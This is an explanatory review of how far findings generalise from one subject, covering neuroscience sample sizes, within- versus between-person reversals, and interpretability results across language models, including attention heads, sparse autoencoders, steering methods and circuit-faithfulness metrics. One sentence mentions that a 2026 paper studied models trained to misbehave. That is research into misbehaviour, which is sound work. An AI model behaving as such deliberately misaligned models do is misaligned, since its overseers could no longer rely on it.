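If 10% of animals are outliers of a single kind, a study of one animal reaches the wrong conclusion 10% of the time. Requiring two animals to agree cuts this to 1%, but the two disagree in 18% of studies. With three animals and a majority rule, every study reaches a conclusion and only 2.8% are wrong. Laurens therefore recommends three animals where possible.

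Psarou and colleagues, who include Fries and Maris, reply that the result depends on the assumed share of outliers. If 20% of animals are outliers, the majority rule is wrong 10.4% of the time. Its error rate stays below 5% only if outliers make up no more than about 13% of the population. They add that a researcher who already knows that 87% of animals give the same result needs only one animal to find out what that result is.

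This last point goes too far. With 13% outliers, a single animal would mislead the researcher 13% of the time, and reducing that to 5% is a real gain. But Psarou and colleagues are right that three animals can't show that outliers are rare. If two of three animals show an effect, the lower bound on its prevalence is only 9%. Laurens's rule is useful when researchers have good independent reasons to expect the animals to be similar, but it can't replace those reasons.

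Requiring a significant result in every animal also makes real effects easier to miss. If the test in each of three animals has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, all three will detect it only 73% of the time.

Fries and Maris recommend that journals accept studies of one animal, and that researchers who want to generalise use at least five. They chose five because it is the smallest number that puts the bound on prevalence above 50%, the lowest level they regard as useful. That cutoff is a judgement, and a researcher who wants to know whether a mechanism occurs at all can learn something from a bound below 50%.

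### When people differ in one direction and change in the other

Comparing people doesn't show what happens within each person, however many people are compared. On many tests, faster people tend to be more accurate, yet a person who hurries makes more mistakes. The emotion-regulation study raised the same problem with reappraisal and mood. *Mean and variability in functional brain activations differentially predict executive function* (2017) had also warned that associations within people can be the opposite of those between people.

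Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, tested for such reversals in 4,423 ABCD children. Each child did a stop-signal task in the scanner, pressing a button to show which way an arrow pointed but holding back if a stop signal appeared, as it did in 60 of the 360 trials.

The time a child takes to cancel a movement can't be observed directly, because a successful stop produces no button press. The researchers used a computational model to estimate it for every stop trial. They then correlated average stopping time with average brain activity during successful stops across children. They also tested whether activity within each child rose or fell on trials when stopping took longer.

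Children whose average stopping time was shorter had more activity in most of the 14 brain networks. Within the same child, activity in several networks was higher on the slower trials. In five networks, including ones involved in movement, hearing and visual attention, the association between stopping speed and activity had opposite signs across children and within a child. Both patterns can hold if quick stoppers have stronger responses overall and every child's brain activity increases on difficult trials.

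The difference also appeared with ordinary reaction times, so it doesn't depend on the computational model. Children with slower reactions had more activity in the default mode network, but each child's activity there tended to be lower on slow trials. Another measure was how long children delayed their response in case a stop signal appeared. Its correlations between children were positive in all 14 networks, while those within children were mostly negative.

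The two analyses don't use exactly the same measure of brain activity, which could exaggerate the contrast. Mistry and colleagues therefore tried four ways of making the comparison for each of four behavioural measures. The results within and between children differed in all 16 cases, but they didn't always point in opposite directions. Sometimes there was a clear association within children and almost none between them.

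Even the average association within children may not describe every child. The researchers divided the children into those who seemed to expect a stop signal more as ordinary trials went by and those who seemed to expect it less. In half of the networks, the association between stopping time and activity had opposite signs in the two groups. This result is less secure than the main one, because in the model a long run of ordinary trials shortens the estimated stopping time in one group and lengthens it in the other. If activity rose during such runs in all the children, the two groups would show opposite associations even if their brains did not differ.

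Detecting the average associations within children took far fewer participants than detecting a typical brain-wide association. One of the clearest was that the right anterior insula was less active on trials when children were more cautious, which appeared in over 95% of random samples of 25 children. Some of the others needed larger samples.

A correlation across individuals therefore doesn't reveal the mechanism in any one of them. It may still help predict which children stop quickly, but it doesn't imply that raising a child's brain activity would make that child stop faster. Within the same child, activity is often higher on slow trials. That association doesn't establish the cause either, because a difficult stop could produce the extra activity rather than result from it. Finding the cause takes an intervention, such as the arm cast.

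### When one case is enough

Fries and Maris ask how many talking dogs a journal should require before publishing a report of one. One dog would be enough, because the claim is only that a talking dog exists. The same reasoning applies to a less surprising effect in one person or animal if three conditions hold.

The effect has to be large compared with the individual's ordinary variation, so that researchers can detect it in a feasible number of trials or scans. They should also be able to repeat the intervention, or at least start and stop it. One change after one intervention could be a coincidence, but a change that appears each time the intervention starts and fades each time it stops is hard to explain unless the intervention caused it.

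Finally, the claim has to be limited to the individual studied or to the existence of the effect. The casting study supports the claim that losing the use of an arm can change the brain's connectivity within days. It doesn't establish that this happens in most people, because even with a perfect test and a random draw, three people who all show the effect put the lower bound on the share of people who have it at only 37%. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence that people's motor systems respond alike.

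## Mechanisms and methods found in one language model and tested in others

Interpretability findings also usually start from a single subject, one language model. Researchers can train a second network with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, then check whether the same circuit forms. They cannot repeat a person's development in this way.

Trott quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who explained in 2020 why it matters whether the same mechanisms appear in every model. If they do, researchers can catalogue the mechanisms, as chemists did with the elements, and use the catalogue on new models. Otherwise, researchers have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

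### What counts as the same mechanism

A neuroscientist who compares two people knows roughly where to look, because the motor cortex is in about the same place in everyone. Attention heads have no fixed places. The heads within a layer are interchangeable before training starts, so there is no reason for head 2 of layer 3 to do the same job in two networks. Trott proposes five ways in which a component of one network can correspond to a component of another:

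- Function: both components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: both are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Development: both appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: both interact with other components in the same way, for example by using the output of the same kind of head.
- Configuration: the weights or activations of both have a similar geometry.

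Of the five criteria, Trott strictly requires only a match in function. Trott argues that matches on the other four make it more convincing that two circuits are the same, and that a mismatch can be informative when it goes with a difference in model size or training. This extra evidence is useful because different algorithms can perform the same task. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing this in small networks.

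Another objection is that software may soon find the circuits in any new model automatically, so nobody would need to extrapolate from one model to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results, and that having one would itself be a sign of progress. That is a good reason for a scientist to want such a theory, but it matters less to an engineer who has to check one particular model and can test it directly.

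### Attention heads that look one token back

Trott tested two of the five kinds of correspondence, position and development, on a very simple component. A head divides its attention among the current token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. For each head, Trott averaged the share that went to the immediately preceding token:

score = (1/(*n* − 1)) × the sum, from token 2 to token *n*, of the attention that each token pays to the one before it

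The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. The networks were Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia family for studies of this kind. Trott used nine seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training.

In networks of all four sizes, attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the way through training. A single curve fitted to the highest-scoring head in every network at every checkpoint accounted for 95% of the variation. The curves of same-size networks trained from different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different-size networks correlated at 0.95.

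The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The timing is also imprecise. The Pythia developers saved no copies between steps 512 and 1,000, so a head that formed at step 600 looks the same as one that formed at step 900. Still, the heads consistently appeared near the beginning of training, although they could have appeared at any time in its 143,000 steps.

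The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across the four model sizes, the middle layers showed only a weak tendency to score highest.

Larger networks developed these heads slightly earlier, and their best head had a higher score. Part of the difference in scores may come from comparing only the best head in each network. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike.

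When all nine seeds of one size show an effect, the prevalence formula for small samples gives a lower bound of 72% on the share of networks trained the same way that have it. The true share is probably much higher for a head this simple and useful. Trott accepts that the case is easy and says this was the point, since researchers who hope to generalise should at least succeed here. A failure would have been more informative than the success. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the networks use the result.

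### Telling one lamb from another

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more demanding task, working out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. The word "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". People had rated how closely the meanings were related in 504 pairs of such sentences. The researchers measured the distance between a network's activations for the ambiguous word in the two sentences. In Pythia-14M, this distance accounted for 15% of the variation in the human ratings, and in Pythia-410M it accounted for 52%.

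In the standard release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. To test whether these heads mattered, Rivière and Trott zeroed the weights that direct their attention. Averaged over training, the network lost about 21% more of its original performance than it did when other heads in the same layer were disabled. Disabling the six best candidates in Pythia-410M had an effect about 30 times smaller, and no effect by the last layer. The larger network may have several heads that can do the same job.

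They then repeated the attention measurements on nine more seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, performance changed sharply at about the same point in training, and the attention of the key head rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The seeds differed in their final performance and in the location of the key head, which was in layer 3 in about half of them and layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who had studied only the standard release could have reported that Pythia-14M resolves ambiguous words in layer 3, which would have been wrong for about half of the retrained networks.

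Both studies found the same split between layers 3 and 4, but they used the same networks and probably measured some of the same heads. In the original sentences, the informative word comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token scores well. When Rivière and Trott changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the standard release attended to "of" instead, while the other still attended to "friendly".

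The evidence from the other seeds is also weaker than the evidence from the standard release. The researchers showed that a head with the right attention pattern recurs across seeds, but they tested its effect on performance, by disabling heads, only in the standard release of Pythia-14M.

### Networks trained more than once

Tests like these depend on someone having trained the same network several times and published the results. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released the seeds that both studies used and described the earlier collections:

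| Collection | Networks | Parameters | Checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 runs (2021) | 10 | 124 and 355 million | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs (2022) | 25 | 110 million | 28, for five of the runs |
| Llama 2 runs (2024) | 10 | 7 billion | 21, not public |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 10 at each of five sizes | 14 to 410 million | 154 per run |

BERT, the model behind the MultiBERTs, fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so that collection says little about current chatbots.

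Van der Wal and colleagues report that each seed of their PolyPythias models changes both the starting weights and the way the training documents are packed into batches, but Rivière and Trott say the models were all trained on the same sequence of tokens. If van der Wal and colleagues are right, either change could have moved the key head from one layer to the other.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was mostly stable, with similar accuracy across seeds of the same size. The two exceptions among the 50 networks were both among the ten of the largest size, 410 million parameters, and the training error of both had jumped suddenly during training. A researcher with a single network of this size therefore has a real chance of studying an unusual one.

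Networks with similar accuracy can still differ in which questions they answer correctly. On two sets of science questions, the researchers measured how often networks trained with different seeds chose the same answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The value settled at about 0.5. An explanation of one network's answer to a particular question may therefore not apply to another network's answer.

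The main limitation of these collections is the size of their networks. The largest networks in PolyPythias have 410 million parameters, and on four of the eight benchmarks every network in the collection did no better than guessing, so researchers can't use them to find the mechanisms behind the abilities those benchmarks test. Trott and Rivière also suggest OLMo 2, an open model family with public checkpoints, which would allow tests outside the Pythia family.

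Versions of one model trained from different random seeds are no more a representative sample of language models than monkeys from a single colony are of their species. Trott notes that even the full set of existing models wouldn't be representative, because laboratories build models for particular scientific or commercial purposes. Some may think this makes generalisation too hard to study, but Trott replies that the difficulty doesn't make the question less important, and that a study of position or relation doesn't need checkpoints.

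### Neurons and features that don't come back

Units smaller than attention heads recur much less often. A neuron is one unit within a layer, with a single activation for each token. Gurnee and colleagues ran five GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, on the same 100 million tokens and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

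A neuron's best match among tens of thousands of candidates will always correlate with it to some extent. The researchers therefore also found the best match among random mixtures of the other network's neurons, and subtracted that correlation. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four networks, was above 0.5. In the larger version of GPT-2 that they tested, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2.

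Sampling error in these correlations is negligible. The 1/√*n* rule gives a standard error of 0.0001 for 100 million tokens. Neighbouring tokens are related, which makes the true figure larger, but it is still tiny. The threshold is uncertain, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. A lower threshold would classify more neurons as universal.

The neurons that recur across networks are easier to understand than most. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. A neuron that has a good match in one other network usually has one in all the others. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) also compared five GPT-2 networks and reports that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them made the networks' predictions significantly worse.

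The information that networks represent can be much more stable across seeds than the neurons they use to represent it. A network can spread information over many neurons, and a network trained from another seed can spread the same information over a different set, so the other 96% to 99% of neurons may still do similar work in every network. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to read seven properties from the activations, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the representations were similar across seeds.

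Sparse autoencoders are supposed to get around this problem by finding the meaningful features that the neurons jointly encode. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the same features when the language model and training data stay the same and only the autoencoder's random seed changes. This tests the reliability of the instrument, much as scanning the same person again tests the reliability of a scanner.

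The features come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other. Each feature has one list of weights for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activations. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both lists paired it with the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

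Many of the features that had no counterpart still had a clear meaning, although shared features were easier to interpret on average. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

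The design of the SAE affects these figures a good deal. Overlap fell with more features and rose with longer training. Llama's SAEs had four times as many features as Pythia's, so their lower overlap isn't necessarily due to the larger language model. An older type of SAE was more stable, and earlier studies that used it with fewer features found that over 90% of features were shared.

A researcher who finds an interpretable feature can still test whether it affects the model's behaviour, and the result doesn't depend on whether another sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have found the same feature. But a single SAE can't provide a complete list of features. If it has none for some concept, an SAE trained with a different random seed may have one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that researchers shouldn't regard its features as the ones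 the model really uses.

### Why induction heads recur

Induction heads, which complete repeated sequences such as "Dr" followed by a surname, are the best-known mechanism found again in other models. Trott counts four kinds of correspondence. Researchers have found heads with this function in models of many sizes, the heads develop along similar lines during training, they tend to be at similar relative depths, and they work with a head that attends to the previous token. The last is true by definition, so only the first three, which could have turned out differently, count as evidence.

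Different research groups have found that induction heads form at similar points in training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that they form after about 2.5 billion tokens. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that induction heads and several other types of specialised head appear in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Heads that attend to the previous token appear at about 2 billion tokens, which is consistent with induction heads depending on them.

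Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur across models when so much else doesn't. They operate directly on tokens, so researchers didn't have to define them in terms of a human concept that the network may not use. They are also clearly useful for predicting the next token, which is what training rewards. Both reasons are plausible, but Trott arrived at them by looking at a mechanism already known to recur. To test them, researchers would need to use them to predict which other mechanisms will recur, then check those predictions.

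Induction heads recur across models, but this doesn't establish what they are for. Researchers still disagree about how much they contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

People who want to change a model's behaviour care more about whether a published method will work on their model than whether its components have counterparts elsewhere. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each used a handful of models.

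The method called DoLa is intended to make answers more factual. It converts the activations at an early layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, as if the later layers did not exist, and compares this with the model's final prediction. For each token that the model considers reasonably likely, it computes

score = log(final probability / early probability)

and so favours tokens whose probability rose most between the two layers. The early layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the final one. The method assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer.

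DoLa's developers had tested only the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models from seven families and chose the best settings for each. These are the percentages of correct answers on two tests of factual accuracy, without and with DoLa:

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
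| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

With DoLa, two of the ten models improved on TruthfulQA, five stayed the same and three got worse. Only Llama 1, the model from the original study, clearly improved on both tests. A scoring error had exaggerated even that model's gain by treating DoLa's scores as log-probabilities. Correcting the error reduced the gain on a different TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

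A study of one model family can get an unrepresentative result by bad luck, and nothing in the retest indicates that DoLa's developers chose Llama 1 because the method worked on it. The retest does suggest why DoLa fails on other model families. In the models that the researchers examined, correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until the same layer, where both rose sharply, so an early layer contains little information about which answer is right.

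The two other methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", most models will answer "small". To make a function vector, researchers average the output of selected attention heads over many such prompts and add up the averages. They then add this sum to the activations at one layer while the model processes a prompt without examples. To make a task vector, they take all the activations at one layer from a prompt with examples and use them to replace the activations at that layer in a prompt without examples. If the method works, the model gives antonyms without any examples in its prompt.

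Da Silva and colleagues tried this with 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples:

| Method | Model–task combinations reaching half of the five-example accuracy | Combinations reaching 90% of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
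| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

With the original settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in more than half of the combinations of model and task. The paper describes a large number of models as showing no improvement, but these figures count combinations, so they don't give the share of models that a method failed to improve.

The figures for the best settings are also too favourable. Da Silva and colleagues varied the layer, the number of heads and the strength of the vector, which gives about 2,000 settings for a model with 32 layers, and kept the highest score. Each test had only 50 word pairs, so a single accuracy has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The highest of 2,000 noisy scores will usually be too high, for the same reason that the largest correlations in a brain-wide study are. The researchers themselves call their summary optimistic, and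 a user who tuned the settings on one set of words would probably get lower accuracy on another.

The retest also contradicts part of the explanation behind function vectors, that a few attention heads carry the task information. That seems right for some tasks, such as translation into English. But when one of the Mistral models had to name capital cities, the vector had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model.

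Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, but function vectors showed almost no pattern across models.

Da Silva and colleagues compared models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other architectural features, but found nothing that explained why some models are more steerable than others. These models also differ in their training data and training methods, all at once. By contrast, collections of models trained from different random seeds vary too little to show what happens when models differ in the ways that real models do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that even where steering works on average, it can have no effect or the wrong effect on some prompts.

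### A claim about language models from 2026

Prominent interpretability papers still make general claims from work centred on one model. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. The paper argues that language models have a small set of internal representations that works in a similar way, and that models can report these representations, hold them in mind and reason with them. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

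The evidence comes from a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later output, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They use this to translate an activation into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it does.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe a case in which researchers replaced a model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. This suggests that the model uses the representation for deliberate answers and not for routine prediction.

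The examples that introduce the method are all from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. The paper also covers two models trained to misbehave, and compares a model before and after the training that makes it an assistant. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude's activations because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, has readouts for some of these, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

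Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on one open-weight model, and his account is part of the external commentary. Most new claims have less support than this in their first weeks, and his replication makes it unlikely that the findings he repeated are specific to Claude. A list of sensible words from another model shows that the lens works on that model. Testing whether the model also has a workspace requires experiments like the exchange of Spanish for French, which test what the model uses those representations for.

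## Findings that rest on a few prompts

A mechanism that appears in many models may still operate only on the kind of prompt researchers happened to use. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago in experiments on how people read words.

### Words and faces as samples

Suppose psychologists want to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. They show 50 people the same ten nouns and ten verbs and time the responses. Some words are easier than others for nearly everyone, perhaps because they are shorter or more familiar. If recognition times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the averages of two randomly chosen sets of ten words will typically differ by about 18 milliseconds (40 × √(2/10)), even if nouns in general are no easier than verbs. Testing more people measures this difference more precisely but doesn't shrink it, so with enough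 people it will be statistically significant.

Herbert H. Clark of Stanford University named this mistake in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. He argued that if everyone sees the same few words, the result holds only for those words, however many people take part. Psychologists responded by running two tests, one that averages over the words and compares people, and another that averages over the people and compares words. *Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?* traces this practice to Clark's proposal.

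Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) argue in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that each of these tests ignores one of the two sources of chance variation, so running both still gives too many false positives. They analyzed brain scans with a single model that treats both the people and the stimuli as samples. Of the 100 brain-imaging experiments they reviewed, 63 needed such a model, but they knew of no study that had used one.

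Their main example was a Human Connectome Project task in which 111 people looked at 20 faces, half of them angry and half fearful, and three simple shapes. The amygdala's response to emotional faces is one of the best-established findings in brain imaging. The *z* scores below are the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty:

| Comparison | Stimuli treated as fixed | Stimuli treated as a sample |
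| --- | --- | --- |
| Amygdala, faces against shapes | *z* = 26 | *z* = 2.8 |
| Amygdala, angry against fearful faces | *z* = 3.3 | *z* = 0.7 |
| Regions with *z* above 3, faces against shapes | 59 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Regions with *z* above 3, angry against fearful faces | 27 of 100 | none |

The estimated responses in the amygdala were about the same size in both analyses, but far more uncertain in the second. The fusiform face area had the strongest response to faces in the first analysis (*z* = 31) and no significant response in the second, because it responded so differently to different faces. A low score in the second analysis therefore means that 20 faces and three shapes are too few to support a conclusion about faces and shapes in general, not that the region doesn't respond to faces. The many other studies of the amygdala are together a much better sample if they used different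 faces.

The new model can also overcorrect slightly. In simulations with 16 stimuli that all had the same effect, it lowered the scores by about 18% when it should not have changed them. A reduction of that size is far too small to explain a drop from 26 to 2.8.

The loss of significance depended on how many stimuli an experiment used. In another task from the same project, participants answered arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and treating the problems as a sample lowered the average *z* score by 4%. In the other half of that task, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and the reduction was 45%. Westfall and colleagues warn that a study with very few stimuli may be unable to reach significance even with thousands of participants. In their simulations, the standard analysis exaggerated results most when there were many people and few stimuli. A consortium dataset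 in which everyone sees the same pictures therefore solves the problem of too few people but makes this exaggeration worse.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Prompts play the same part in an interpretability study as faces do in these experiments. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the most studied circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the prompts vary in controlled ways and the right answer is a single token.

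The researchers made their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. Their main measure was the logit difference between the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

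To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a form of activation patching, running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from another. The second prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output in turn and measured the logit difference. A large drop meant that the head had been supplying information favouring the right name. They then patched the inputs of the heads they had found to see which earlier heads supplied those inputs.

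The circuit has 26 heads, and their main roles are these:

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name-mover heads do the reverse and lower the probability of the name they attend to, possibly to make the model less overconfident.
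- Backup name-mover heads take over the copying when the regular ones stop working.

Patching showed which heads mattered but not what they did, so Wang and colleagues tested some of the roles separately. For instance, they checked whether name-mover heads copy names in general. Given a name, these heads put it among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

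Disabling all the regular name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly compensated. A researcher who had judged the regular heads only by disabling them would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### What the score of 87% depends on

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues disabled every attention head outside it. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other prompts, here three-name prompts from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance, a measure researchers call faithfulness.

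A high score doesn't show that the circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored about as well. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some where the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

The measure also compares only two names, so a circuit could score 100% while making both improbable. The test left the MLPs, the other main components of each layer, running as normal, and the model can't do the task without them.

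*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses this circuit as its main case study of how the ablation method affects the score. It lists six choices a researcher has to make, including which parts of the network to disable, at which tokens, and what to put in their place. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of choices. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes, and report similar results for other known circuits.

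Scores for the same circuit can differ partly because different ablations test different claims. Mean ablation removes only what varies between the prompts. The three-name prompts all lead up to a name, so their average preserves the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing each output with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit has a harder task. Both scores can be correct, but a percentage means little without the ablation method used to get it.

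Miller and colleagues also point out that Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections between heads but tested it by disabling whole heads. The heads they kept could still pass information through connections outside the circuit, so the 87% score applies to something larger than the circuit itself.

Changing the prompts affects the model's behaviour as well as the score. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

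This result is good evidence for the circuit, since it correctly predicted a weakness, but it also shows that the explanation is incomplete. A model that discarded every repeated name would have no names left to choose from in these prompts, yet GPT-2 small still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how it does so.

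### How much circuits change with the prompts and settings

Finding this circuit by hand took many experiments. Newer methods automate the search. They give every connection in the network an importance score, average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the most important connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that the resulting circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts and that researchers should report its uncertainty.

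The importance scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was about half its average. Researchers usually use a fast approximation because the exact calculation is slow, and the standard deviation of the approximate score was often larger than its average.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts equals its average, 100 prompts bring the standard error down to a tenth of the average. But the method then includes or excludes each connection, and a connection near the cutoff can fall on either side by chance. Small errors in the scores can therefore cause large differences between circuits.

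To measure the differences, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model from Meta. Besides the indirect-object task, they used subject–verb agreement and a "greater-than" task, in which the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. They varied the prompts in three ways: resampling one set 100 times with replacement, generating new sets with the same program, and paraphrasing.

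The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. These are the average overlaps:

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
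| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The paper gives overall averages of 0.56 for resampling, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task, where the prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Across the five combinations with all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

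Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands rewording better than sampling noise, but the comparison may not support this. If the sets are the same size, the average scores from two resamples should differ about as much as those from two new sets of prompts, so the circuits should overlap by similar amounts. The circuits also differed in quality. For the indirect-object task in Llama, circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model's answer on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new sets. The two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts.

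The 66% disagreement rate also makes the low overlaps for Llama less surprising, because a circuit that gives a different answer from the model on two-thirds of the prompts hasn't explained the behaviour. The result for GPT-2 small is more informative, because its indirect-object circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts and their overlap was still only 0.67.

Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the greater-than task in Llama Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of ten. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.09, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The difference in size limited the possible overlap to 0.36, but seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections were missing from the larger one.

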